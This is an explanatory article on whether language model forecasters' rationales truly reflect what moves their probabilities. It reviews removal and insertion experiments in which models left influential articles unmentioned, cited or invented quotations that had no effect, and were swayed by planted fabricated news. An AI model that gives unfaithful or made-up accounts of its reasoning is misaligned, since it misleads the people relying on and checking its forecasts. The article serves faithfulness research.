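# Do the written rationales of language model forecasters reflect what drives their probabilities?

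## How a language model forecaster arrives at a probability and a rationale

A language model forecaster is a computer system that estimates how likely a future event is. It uses a large language model, a program like the one behind ChatGPT, which produces text by predicting one small piece after another. Given a question, such as whether a company will file to go public before March, the system returns a number between 0 and 1, called the *stated probability*, and a written explanation, called the *rationale*. Companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen offer these forecasts. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the benchmark ForecastBench score such forecasts against actual outcomes.

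Anyone can score the probability once the outcome is known, but the rationale is harder to judge. The model produces it the same way it produces any other text, and no step in the procedure guarantees that it is a true account of why the probability is 0.70 and not 0.40, though readers take it as one.

### From the question to the number

Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut its policy interest rate at its March meeting. Before anyone can forecast this, somebody has to write resolution criteria, the rules that determine what counts as a yes. These might cover whether a cut at an emergency meeting in February counts, or a cut to only one of the bank's rates. Such details can change a forecast substantially. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked a human forecaster a question about the common cold for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the answer was between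 5% and 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording.

Next comes the search for news. A language model learns from text collected up to some date and has no knowledge of later events unless someone supplies it. Metaculus runs 65 in-house bots that share one prompt and differ mainly in the language model behind them. In general, each bot searches the internet and places a summary of the news in the prompt. More elaborate systems let the model choose its own searches. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in which every query can depend on the results of the one before. They write the process as a chain,

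q → E₁ → E₂ → … → Eₙ → p,

where q is the question, each E is a batch of evidence and p is the probability.

Metaculus has published its prompt for yes-or-no questions. The prompt first describes the model as a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, then gives the question, some background, the resolution criteria, the news summary (presented as the work of a research assistant) and the date. The model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, a scenario that ends in No and a scenario that ends in Yes. The prompt also includes the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". The last line of the answer must be the probability, as a percentage.

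Much of the rationale's content is therefore a response to instructions in the prompt. If the model begins its answer on the rate cut with the fact that the bank has held rates steady for a year, a reader can't infer that this fact weighed heavily in the forecast, because the model would have written something about the status quo anyway.

Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before the answer. The trace is often much longer than the answer, and the company that runs the model may hide it or show only a summary. Metaculus ran two bots on each of eight models, one at a standard setting and one at a setting with more reasoning, and the bot with more reasoning scored higher in all eight pairs. This is good evidence that extra reasoning improves forecasts on average, but it doesn't show whether the evidence cited in the trace for any one question is what influenced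 the probability.

The reasoning trace can fail to reflect what drives the probability because the model generates the probability last, using both the trace and the whole prompt. A figure in the ninth paragraph of the news summary can therefore affect the probability directly, even if the trace never mentions it.

### Several runs and a supervisor

A model's output varies from run to run because the software picks each piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates. One complete run on a question is a *rollout*. The Metaculus bots make five rollouts per question and submit a combination of the results. Suppose five rollouts on the rate cut end at 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.74, and the system submits the median, 0.70. Each rollout also produces a rationale, so four of the five rationales accompany a probability other than the one submitted.

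Alur and colleagues found single runs very unstable. An agent (a model working through its own searches) might miss a key fact or fix on the wrong base rate, which is the frequency of similar events in the past. Their system therefore runs several agents independently. When they showed all the forecasts to another language model and asked it for a final estimate, the estimates were substantially less accurate than a plain average. The model gave too much weight to outlying opinions. They got better results with a supervisor model that reads the agents' reasoning traces, looks for disagreements, and runs further searches to settle them before the system arrives at a combined forecast. Another company, Cassi AI, has a system with a similar last stage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several models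 make forecasts and a further model analyses their reasoning to produce the final one.

In the Bridgewater system there is one more step, and it has no words in it at all. Language models hedge. Alur and colleagues report that an event with a true probability of 0.85 will often get a forecast of about 0.6. To correct for this they apply Platt scaling, a formula that, used this way, pushes probabilities away from 0.5. In its simplest form it multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant a:

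log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a · log(p / (1 − p)).

With an illustrative value of a = 1.5, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.78. No agent's rationale can account for the extra 0.08, because the system adds it after the agents finish writing.

Alexander's test gives a fair idea of what the customer sees. He asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it answered 7%. A short text below the number described what "the agents' reasoning centers on": the hundreds of viruses that cause colds, the tight timeline of the project to stop them, doubts that people would use nasal sprays against a mild illness, and the difficulty of measuring a decline. The system also listed 212 sources.

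That short text is the rationale customers read. It summarizes other texts, each of which is a model's account of its own forecast. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes texts of this kind for the general public, next to forecasts by experts. It prints the reasoning that Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch supplied, with changes only to the formatting. The rationale from a simple bot like those of Metaculus is more direct, because it is the model's own answer to the prompt. Either way, errors can enter at more than one stage. A trace can omit something that affected the probability, and any summary can then omit parts of the trace.

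### Scoring the number

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.70 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bank cuts its rate and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 0.50 to every question scores 0.25. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported ForecastBench scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model.

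The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really holds. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and this is smallest when p = q. With a belief of 0.70, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.90 raises it to 0.25, and so does retreating to 0.50. Many natural-looking rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 0.70 would expect to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by claiming certainty.

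Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which is also proper. In its head-to-head comparisons, if the bot team forecasts 0.70, the human team forecasts 0.80, and the event happens, the bot team gets 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), or about −13 points.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 0.70 occur. The hedging that Platt scaling corrects is a failure of calibration. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still score poorly. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes, so a bot that answered 0.33 every time would have been perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would have been 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have received for always answering 0.5.

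On ordinary questions, the best systems of late 2026 are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters on that benchmark. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them (p = 0.41). The comparison is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, objects that the human baseline was recorded at one point in time from people working largely alone, when superforecasters normally work in teams and keep updating. The company's Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, adds that the newer models and the superforecasters had no questions in common. These are fair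 objections to the ForecastBench result, but they don't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, in which professionals and bots answer the same questions. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Conditional questions (if one party wins, how likely is a crash?) are a likely exception. The experts whom Alexander (2026) consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought that AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters.

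### Plausible, faithful, accurate

None of these scores takes the rationale into account. The Brier score depends only on the probability and the outcome, so a forecast of 0.70 for an event that happens scores 0.09 whether its explanation is excellent, false or missing.

In the rate cut example, the system forecasts 0.70, and its rationale cites a recent speech in which the bank's governor sounded worried about unemployment. The prompt contained that speech and a price from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. A researcher deletes the speech and runs the question again, and the forecast stays at 0.70. The researcher then restores the speech and deletes the market price, and the forecast falls to 0.45. The example assumes that each version had enough rollouts to rule out chance and that no other passage in the prompt repeated what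 the governor said.

This rationale is *plausible*, meaning that it convinces a reader. Central bankers do signal their decisions in speeches, and an economist might well have given the same reason. The forecast may also be right. But the rationale is not *faithful*. A faithful rationale includes what moved the forecast and gives no weight to anything that did not. This one cites the speech, which made no difference, and omits the price, which moved the forecast by 25 points.

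A language model forecaster can reasonably rely on market prices and report this in its rationale. *Not So Fast* quotes the rationale that an AI system wrote for the Federal Reserve's April 2026 meeting in a Financial Times test, in which the system reported that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". This explanation may well be faithful, though it might disappoint a customer who wanted analysis. Testing its faithfulness would require removing the trackers and checking whether the probability changed. Faithfulness also does not guarantee accuracy, since a model could truthfully report that a false rumour had raised its forecast from 0.45 to 0.70.

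Whether rationales are associated with accuracy is a separate question, and answering it takes many forecasts. A researcher might collect a thousand rationales, mark the ones that cite a base rate, and check whether their forecasts have lower Brier scores than the rest. If they do, citing a base rate is a useful sign of a good forecast, even if the base rates had no effect on the probabilities. Stronger models might, for instance, both forecast more accurately and cite base rates more often.

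### Why people want rationales

Some forecasters argue that the reasons behind a forecast are often more valuable than the forecast itself. Tournaments reward accurate numbers on dozens of questions at once, so participants have little reason to write down what they learned, and most of that knowledge is lost. Decision-makers may look at a chart of a forecaster's calibration and still ask how they are supposed to use the number. A written argument gives them facts they can look up, and an explicit model gives them assumptions they can replace with their own. These forecasters would therefore prefer a few questions worked through properly to hundreds of bare probabilities.

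Sceptics reply that rationales take time and that bare numbers are often enough. Few people ask for the reasoning behind a weather forecast, because weather forecasters' track record is good. Even without a track record, a number can show that opinion has shifted, or that two people disagree and ought to talk. The sceptics also suspect that some demand for rationales comes from distrust of forecasting itself. AI-written explanations may not cure that distrust, because critics who used to dismiss the numbers as made up can dismiss the text as a hallucination.

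The sceptics have a point where there is a long record on similar questions. But many of the questions people most want to ask have no such record, so a reader has to rely mostly on the rationale. Nobody can score the 7% forecast on colds until 2040. When Alexander asked two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, they gave 1% and 2.2%. He had allies working for such a treaty, and he kept hoping for one because he thought the question was probably outside what these systems are good at.

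How much a rationale's faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants from it. Someone who wants to learn about colds can do so from an unfaithful rationale, provided its facts are correct. For example, FutureSearch's rationale mentions a 2025 trial in which germicidal ultraviolet light did not significantly reduce infections, which is worth knowing whether or not it affected the 7% forecast. Someone who wants to check the forecast, however, needs to know whether the trial affected it. If the trial turned out to have a serious flaw, the forecast should rise only if the trial had been lowering it, and the reader has only the rationale to judge that from.

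The same difficulty arises when people combine forecasts. Suppose two forecasters each put the rate cut at 0.70, and the probability without any evidence would have been 0.50. The combined probability should be about 0.84 if they relied on independent evidence, but should stay at 0.70 if they relied on the same evidence. People would naturally look at the rationales to tell which case applies. But if one forecaster cites the governor's speech and the other cites weak employment figures, when both probabilities actually came from the same market price, then raising the combined probability to 0.84 counts that price twice.

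## Taking evidence away and checking whether the rationale changes

Researchers run real versions of the deletions imagined in the rate cut example, in experiments called *removal tests*. These tests work well on forecasters that use retrieved news, because the evidence is a list of articles and the software can drop one without rewriting the others.

Suppose the prompt contains five articles. The researcher first runs it unchanged several times to get an average forecast and to measure how much the forecasts and rationales vary when the prompt stays the same. This variation is the *noise floor*. The researcher then deletes article 3, renumbers the rest, runs the shorter prompt the same number of times and compares the results with those from the unchanged prompt. The researcher repeats this for each of the other articles.

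If deleting article 3 moves the forecast by more than the noise floor, a faithful rationale should have mentioned it. If the rationale didn't, the article was an *unmentioned influence*. A rationale can also be unfaithful by citing article 3 as a reason when deleting it doesn't change the forecast.

### One article at a time

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for unmentioned influences on the forecasts of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that the company Eternis trained for forecasting. The questions were open-ended, such as where the first court hearing would be held for a rapper charged with a terror offence. The model chose its own answer, a few words long, and stated the probability that the answer was right.

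Sarfati and colleagues used 354 questions whose prompts contained at least one news article. For each article, they made a version of the prompt without it and ran that version three times. As a control, they ran the 354 original prompts through the same software. They measured the change in the forecast as the absolute difference between the control average and the average without the article.

To measure the change in reasoning, they compared the wording of the reasoning traces. Their similarity score is the average of two numbers, one for how many words two traces share and one for how closely their sequences of characters match. They compared the control traces with each other, then compared control traces with traces from the shortened prompt:

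reasoning change = (similarity among control traces) − (similarity of control traces to traces without the article).

Zero is the noise floor. If control traces score 0.42 against each other and 0.35 against the traces without the article, the reasoning change is 0.07, and the removal altered the wording more than a rerun would. If the second figure is 0.43, the result is −0.01 and counts as no change. (These figures are only illustrative.)

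The experiment produced 1,303 pairs, each consisting of a question and a removed article. The rank correlation between forecast change and reasoning change was 0.215, where 1 means the two put the pairs in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. In 460 pairs, the forecast moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning didn't change by more than the noise floor, which Sarfati and colleagues call stealth influence.

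### How much of the 23% could be noise

If the figure is right, a user who reads the trace to find out which articles influenced the forecast would miss about one in four of them. But the reasoning measure and the forecast measure each give a reason to doubt the figure.

Word overlap between two traces doesn't show whether the original trace mentioned the removed article. Suppose a trace spends a paragraph on each of four articles and half a sentence on the fifth. Removing the fifth article takes out only that half sentence and barely affects the overlap, so the pair can fall below the noise floor even though the original trace cited the article. The error can also go the other way. Removing an article may change the wording of a trace that never mentioned it, and the pair then counts as one in which the reasoning responded. A direct test would check whether the control traces cite the article.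 Sarfati and colleagues recorded whether traces cite the removed article by name or title, but they report no figures for this, so it's unclear how many of the 107 cases are true omissions.

The other doubt is whether forecast shifts above the 0.05 threshold stand out from ordinary variation between runs on the same prompt. Sarfati and colleagues expected that they would, but report no result on this. Their control runs account for noise in the reasoning measure, but they count any forecast shift above 0.05 as real.

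It is easy to work out roughly how much this could matter. Let σ be the standard deviation of the probability across single runs on one prompt. If removing an article has no effect at all, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2/3) ≈ 0.82σ.

If the variation is roughly normal, such a difference exceeds 0.05 about 0.2% of the time when σ = 0.02, 22% of the time when σ = 0.05, and more than half the time when σ = 0.10.

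If σ is 0.05 and three quarters of the 1,303 removals had no effect on the forecast, about 216 of those pairs would cross the threshold by chance. If the removals didn't affect the traces either, the reasoning change would fall below zero in about half of them. That would give 108 pairs with a moved forecast and unchanged reasoning, and the experiment found 107. An ordinary amount of variation would therefore be enough to produce the result, but nobody has published σ for this model, so this doesn't show that the result is noise.

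Measurements on other models leave it unclear whether the threshold is safe. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, repeated forecasts of whether cancer trials would run to completion and found a median standard deviation of about 2 points, small enough to make the threshold safe. But DeepSeek's model gave the same number every time for 43% of its forecasts, while some of its others jumped between 0 and 100. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) describes three forecasts from identical prompts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance was between responses and only 4% between runs. However, if a set of probabilities had the same split and an overall standard deviation of 0.25, the standard deviation between runs would be 0.05, which is the troublesome case above.

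Eternis-Forecaster 8B may vary more than usual between runs, because its answer can change as well as its confidence. In a separate check, Sarfati and colleagues ran each question ten times and got between 1.9 and 3.5 different answers on average, depending on how much randomness they allowed. The recorded change can also miss an article's effect, because it compares only confidence. If the model names one court with a confidence of 0.60, and a different court with the same confidence once an article is removed, the recorded change is zero even though removing the article changed the forecast completely.

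Another weakness is that all the pairs from one question share the same three control runs. If those runs happen to average 0.06 too high, every article on that question can look influential.

Noise would also weaken the correlation of 0.215. If half the variance in each measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.43 would appear as about 0.215. But noise probably doesn't explain all of the weakness, since a perfect correlation would look this weak only if nearly four fifths of the variance in both measures were noise. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the wording of this model's traces is only loosely related to its forecasts. It doesn't reliably show how often influences go unmentioned, and the true rate could be higher or lower than 23%.

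### Quoted evidence that makes no difference

In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) tested for the opposite failure, in which a rationale cites evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on. Two language models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, read clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. In one task the models gave the probability that a trial would stop early, and in another they estimated how many participants it would enrol. With each forecast, they quoted up to five passages word for word from the protocol as evidence. For 250 protocols per task, Shen deleted the quoted passages, resubmitted the rest and recorded the new forecast.

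The test uses two standard measures. Let x be the full text, r the cited passages, x∖r the text without them, and f the forecast. *Comprehensiveness* is the average change when the cited passages are gone:

comp(r) = E |f(x) − f(x∖r)|.

*Sufficiency* is the average change when only the cited passages remain:

suff(r) = E |f(x) − f(r)|.

E stands for the average over all protocols. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because the forecast should depend on the cited passages, and low sufficiency, because those passages should be enough to reproduce the forecast. In the rate cut example, deleting the speech left the forecast at 0.70, and deleting the market price lowered it to 0.45. If the prompt contained only the speech and the price, a rationale that cites only the speech has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.25, the worst result on both measures in this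 example, while one that cites only the price has the best result, with a comprehensiveness of 0.25 and a sufficiency of 0.

Deleting any text may move a forecast, so Shen also deleted randomly chosen passages, equal in number to the cited ones and similar in total length. These are the results for the probability that a trial would stop early:

| | deepseek-v4-flash | GPT-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|
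| Average change after deleting cited passages | 0.152 | 0.109 |
| Average change after deleting random passages | 0.110 | 0.091 |
| Average change after keeping only cited passages | 0.226 | 0.140 |
| Average change after keeping only random passages | 0.275 | 0.174 |
| Forecasts exactly the same after deleting cited passages | 37% | 14% |
| Quotations that could not be found in the protocol | 17% | 16% |

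The cited passages mattered a little more than random ones, by a factor of 1.4 for deepseek-v4-flash and 1.2 for GPT-5.6-terra. Most of the effect of deleting them would have occurred with any deletion of that size. When the forecast did change, it moved in the direction the rationale implied for about 73% of protocols with either model. (Shen's own method, a small classifier that reads another model's activations, did better on this task, with a ratio of 2.6.)

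For 37% of protocols, deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability after all the evidence it had quoted was removed. Rounding explains part of this, because the model used only 14 different probabilities, all multiples of 5%. If its underlying estimate moved from 0.62 to 0.58, it would write 0.60 both times. An identical answer therefore shows only that the effect was small, probably under five points. A reader would still expect a larger change after the five best reasons for a forecast were removed.

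The missing quotations are a more basic problem. Across both tasks, Shen could not find 16–19% of the quotations anywhere in the protocol, even after allowing for small differences in wording. Anyone with the protocol can catch this error without running a model. It also makes the deletion test less complete, because the test can't cover quotations that aren't in the protocol.

The rationales did better on the number of participants, where deleting the cited passages changed the estimate about 1.8 times as much as deleting random ones. This may be because a single line, such as a title that calls the trial a pilot study, can nearly determine the number. Whether a trial will stop early depends on many weak clues, which these models did not use well. Their balanced accuracy on that task was 61% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%. When a forecast is close to guesswork, there may be little reasoning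 behind it for a rationale to reflect, so these ratios may not hold for the best forecasters.

Some of the unchanged forecasts may also have come from memory. Fezzi gave four models the designs of cancer trials without their titles or registry numbers, and the models supplied the correct registry number for 43–69% of the trials. A model that recognizes a trial may not need the passages it quotes, but its rationale is still unfaithful if it presents those passages as the reason for its forecast.

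### When two articles report the same fact

A model may also keep its forecast after a deletion because the remaining text contains the same information. News coverage often repeats information, so a removal test can give the wrong answer even without noise.

Suppose articles A and B both report that the central bank's governor has promised a rate cut. The forecast is 0.60 if the prompt includes either article or both, and 0.30 if it includes neither. A researcher who removes each article separately from the full prompt sees no change and concludes that neither had any influence, even though removing both lowers the forecast by 0.30.

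Comprehensiveness has the same problem. A rationale that cites only A has a comprehensiveness of 0, as if A were irrelevant. Its sufficiency is also 0, because A alone produces the full forecast of 0.60, but on that measure 0 is a perfect score. This is a good reason to report both measures.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, gives a more sensible answer. Imagine adding the articles to an empty prompt one by one. If A comes first, it raises the forecast by 0.30 and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, B adds 0.30 and A adds nothing. Each article's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the possible orders:

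A: (0.30 + 0) / 2 = 0.15
B: (0 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.15.

For n articles, with v(S) as the forecast from a set S of articles, the general formula for article i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the articles in S come before i.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies the method to a related problem, how to credit the documents behind a summary, and lists the method's attractive properties. The values add up to the total effect (here 0.30), documents that contribute equally get equal values, and a document that never changes anything gets zero. No other rule has all the properties on the paper's list. When there are duplicates, removing one item at a time does much worse than this method. *Semantic Cooperative Games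 for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every contributor has an identical clone. Removing any one contributor changes nothing, so each appears worthless.

Shapley values can be the same whether either article is enough to move the forecast or both are needed. Suppose instead that A reports that the governor will cut rates if inflation is below 2%, and B reports that inflation is 1.8%. The forecast might be 0.30 with neither article or only one, and 0.60 with both. Removing either article now lowers the forecast by the full 0.30, but the Shapley values are again 0.15 each. Faithful rationales would explain that either report was enough in the earlier case and that both were needed in this one. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to look at the forecast for each combination of articles, not only at the Shapley values.

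The main obstacle to testing every combination of articles is the number of prompts required. Five articles require 32 prompts, while removing one article at a time requires six, including the unchanged prompt. For ten articles, the numbers are 1,024 and 11. Researchers therefore use approximations or remove only one article at a time. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a paper on choosing passages for a prompt, calls single removals a reasonable choice on a low computing budget but less accurate and robust.

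Each of the 1,303 pairs in the Eternis experiment comes from removing a single article, so some of the 843 articles that moved the forecast by 0.05 or less may have mattered jointly with another article. Articles that repeat the same information would also weaken the link between changes in the forecast and changes in the reasoning, even for a faithful model. When one is removed, the model can cite another, which changes the wording of the trace but not the forecast.

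Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, compared Shapley values with language models' own choices of evidence, though in marking rather than forecasting. Nine models rated the feedback teachers gave in classroom transcripts from 1 to 7 and listed the ten sentences that mattered most. The researchers then deleted those sentences one by one. For the most responsive model, each deletion lowered the rating by 0.039 on average, or about 0.4 points over all ten. Random deletions had almost no average effect. The models' lists shared only one or two sentences out of ten with lists based on approximate Shapley values.

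This result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The Shapley values came from smaller, specially trained models, which may have relied on different sentences from the models being tested. Bueno and colleagues also averaged signed changes, so a deletion that raises a rating cancels one that lowers it. Shen's measures avoid this by using absolute changes.

### Whether removal tests suit language models

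Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that tests of this general type are unsuitable for language models' explanations of their own answers. Their opinion paper contains no new experiments, but the argument deserves a reply because it applies to everything above.

Researchers developed these tests for older classifiers, which always return the same output for the same input. Language models often don't, so the answer or explanation may change after a deletion for unrelated reasons. Trivial edits can also change a language model's output, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can be enough. Finally, the tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, but a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training.

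Variation between runs is a strong objection to tests that run each prompt once, but a much weaker one to tests with repeated runs and a noise floor, which can separate the effect of a deletion from the variation that would have occurred anyway. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that tests allow for this variation. Their point about knowledge from training doesn't rule out removal tests either. They accept that if an explanation attributes the answer to certain passages, and the answer stays the same without them, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The redundancy example shows that this inference holds only if the rest of the prompt doesn't repeat those passages.

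Sensitivity to trivial edits is harder to deal with, because rerunning the same prompt doesn't measure it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases, so the 14.9% figure alone isn't good evidence of gender bias.

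In another experiment, with 100 medical cases and two Llama models, Yang and colleagues compared the effects of various edits with the variation between repeated runs and with the effect of a harmless rewording of similar size. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than the variation between runs. In 12 of those 14, the effect could not be distinguished from that of rewording. The size of the rewording matters because larger rewordings change more answers. On one question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the reworded portion of the text grew from 5% to 60%. The comparison with rewording can still detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's, far above the rewording baseline.

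By this standard, the control in the Eternis experiment is too lenient. Deleting an article also shortens the prompt and renumbers later articles, and either change might shift the forecast regardless of what the article reported. A better control would delete an irrelevant article of the same length, or replace the real article with an irrelevant one. Shen's random passages come closer to this, although some were probably relevant to the forecast, which would make the cited passages look less important than they were.

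These problems make removal tests expensive, though still possible. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.05, a researcher needs about eight runs per prompt for chance alone to push fewer than 5% of differences past the 0.05 threshold. If the standard deviation is 0.10, they need 31. For a prompt with five articles, removing each article on its own would then take 186 runs, and computing a full set of Shapley values would take 992. That is affordable with a small model, but at $8 per run, the cost of Alexander's forecast about colds, the Shapley values for one question would cost almost $8,000.

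## Adding evidence and checking whether the rationale admits its influence

An *insertion test* adds a piece of evidence to the prompt instead of removing one. The researcher then checks whether the forecast moves and whether the rationale mentions the addition. In the rate cut example, a researcher might invent an article in which the central bank's governor rules out any cut before the summer, and place it among the genuine news. If the forecast falls from 0.70 to 0.20 and the rationale never mentions the governor's statement, the article is an unmentioned influence.

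The method is older than language model forecasters. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes a program trained to insert words that would change a model's answer. An explanation that didn't mention the inserted words counted as unfaithful. For one model and dataset, the program found such an insertion for 46% of the examples. Even a tiny insertion can change the answer, as adding the words "one times" did in an example from *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). A whole news article is much harder to overlook, so one would expect forecasters to mention it more often.

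Inserting an invented event also avoids the redundancy problem in removal tests, because nothing else in the prompt reports the event. The researcher knows exactly what to look for in the rationale. But an invented article may differ from ordinary news in ways that affect the result.

### One misleading article per question

Sarfati and colleagues ran an insertion test on the same small model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, with 489 questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each question. It then read the forecaster's three reasoning traces for each question and rated whether each trace cited the article and whether it accepted, weighed or rejected the article.

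| | Trace mentions the article | Trace doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast follows the article | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Forecast resists the article | 14.7% | 1.6% |

The model was very easy to mislead, but its traces nearly always mentioned the article that had misled it. It followed the article on 409 questions, and the traces left the article out on only 12 of those (2.9%). In the other cases, a reader of the traces would at least know which article to check.

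The 2.9% figure slightly understates how often traces omit the article, because a question counts as "mentioned" if any one of its three traces cites it. Counted individually, 46 of 1,227 traces (just under 4%) followed the article without citing it. Of those 46, 36 came from the 12 questions where none of the three traces cited the article. If every trace had an independent 4% chance of omitting the article, three omissions on the same question would almost never happen in a sample of this size. So the omissions probably depend on something about those questions or articles. For instance, a trace might state the invented fact as common knowledge without citing a source.

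### Why 2.9% and 23% are not comparable

The removal test on this model gave a rate of 23% for unmentioned influences. Sarfati and colleagues warn that this rate and the 2.9% have different denominators. The 23% is a share of question–article pairs in which removing a genuine article moved the forecast by more than 0.05, while the 2.9% is a share of questions on which the model followed an invented article. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't show that the model is more open about false evidence than about genuine evidence.

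The tests differ even more in how they define a mention. In the insertion test, a judge read the trace and decided whether it cited the article. The removal test compared only the wording of traces, so it could count an article as unmentioned even if a trace briefly cited it.

The two experiments also used different kinds of articles. Each inserted article addressed its question directly, while the removed articles were whatever the search had found, and several of those may have repeated each other. A fair comparison would use the same judge to look for citations in both experiments and compare only articles that moved the forecast by similar amounts.

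Even within one experimental design, the choice of judge can substantially change how often a model's reasoning is found to acknowledge a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to 10,276 cases in which a hint planted in the prompt had changed a model's answer. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. The same search followed by a panel of language models found one in 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4, the version that Sarfati and colleagues used, found one in 69.7%.

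The gap was largest for hints about the user's beliefs, where the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude 53.9%. Claude was supposed to accept only traces that treated the hint as a reason for the answer, while the phrase search accepted any mention. Sarfati and colleagues asked their judge about citation and stance separately, which should help. But a rate as low as 2.9% could still change considerably under a stricter standard, because a trace can cite an article in passing and rely on it heavily.

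### An invented event in front of larger models

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reports a larger experiment with five newer models: GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.7 and GLM-5.3. The models answered 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. They forecast a percentage return for each share price question and a probability for each of the others.

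The researchers placed an invented article above four genuine passages. Their main measure is *reversal*, the share of forecasts that had opposed the article and moved to its side. A stock forecast reverses when it switches between a rise and a fall, and a probability reverses when it crosses 0.5. They also counted changed decisions. For stocks, the decision was up, down, or no call if the predicted move was too small to act on.

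| | Share prices | Prediction markets |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed forecasts that reversed with the invented article | 82% | 74% |
| Opposed forecasts that reversed without it | 17% | 5% |
| Decisions changed by the invented article | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions changed by a genuine article in the same position | 22% | 17% |

The 82% pools three of the models and the 74% pools four. The 17% in the second row comes from running the original prompt again, and the 5% comes from runs in which the model never received the article. Chance explains more of the stock result, because many stock forecasts are close to zero and a small change can flip their sign, but it still explains only a small part. The article reversed 76% of the forecasts on the 83 stock questions where the original forecast was large enough to act on. Sports forecasts were reversed least often, at 51%, compared with 88% for politics.

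The comparison with the genuine article shows that the effect doesn't come from simply adding new text at the top of the prompt. But it doesn't show that models give an article more weight because it is invented. Zhang and Stadie wrote each invented article to support a particular answer, whereas a genuine article might support either answer or have little bearing on the question. For example, one invented article reported that regulators had fined Disney $2.5 billion. A real fine of that size should lower a forecast of Disney's share price, while genuine news about something minor should not.

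How far a forecast should move depends on how likely the report is to be true. Call that probability r. If a false report tells us nothing about the outcome, the forecast in the rate cut example should be

P(cut) = r × P(cut if the report is true) + (1 − r) × P(cut if it is false).

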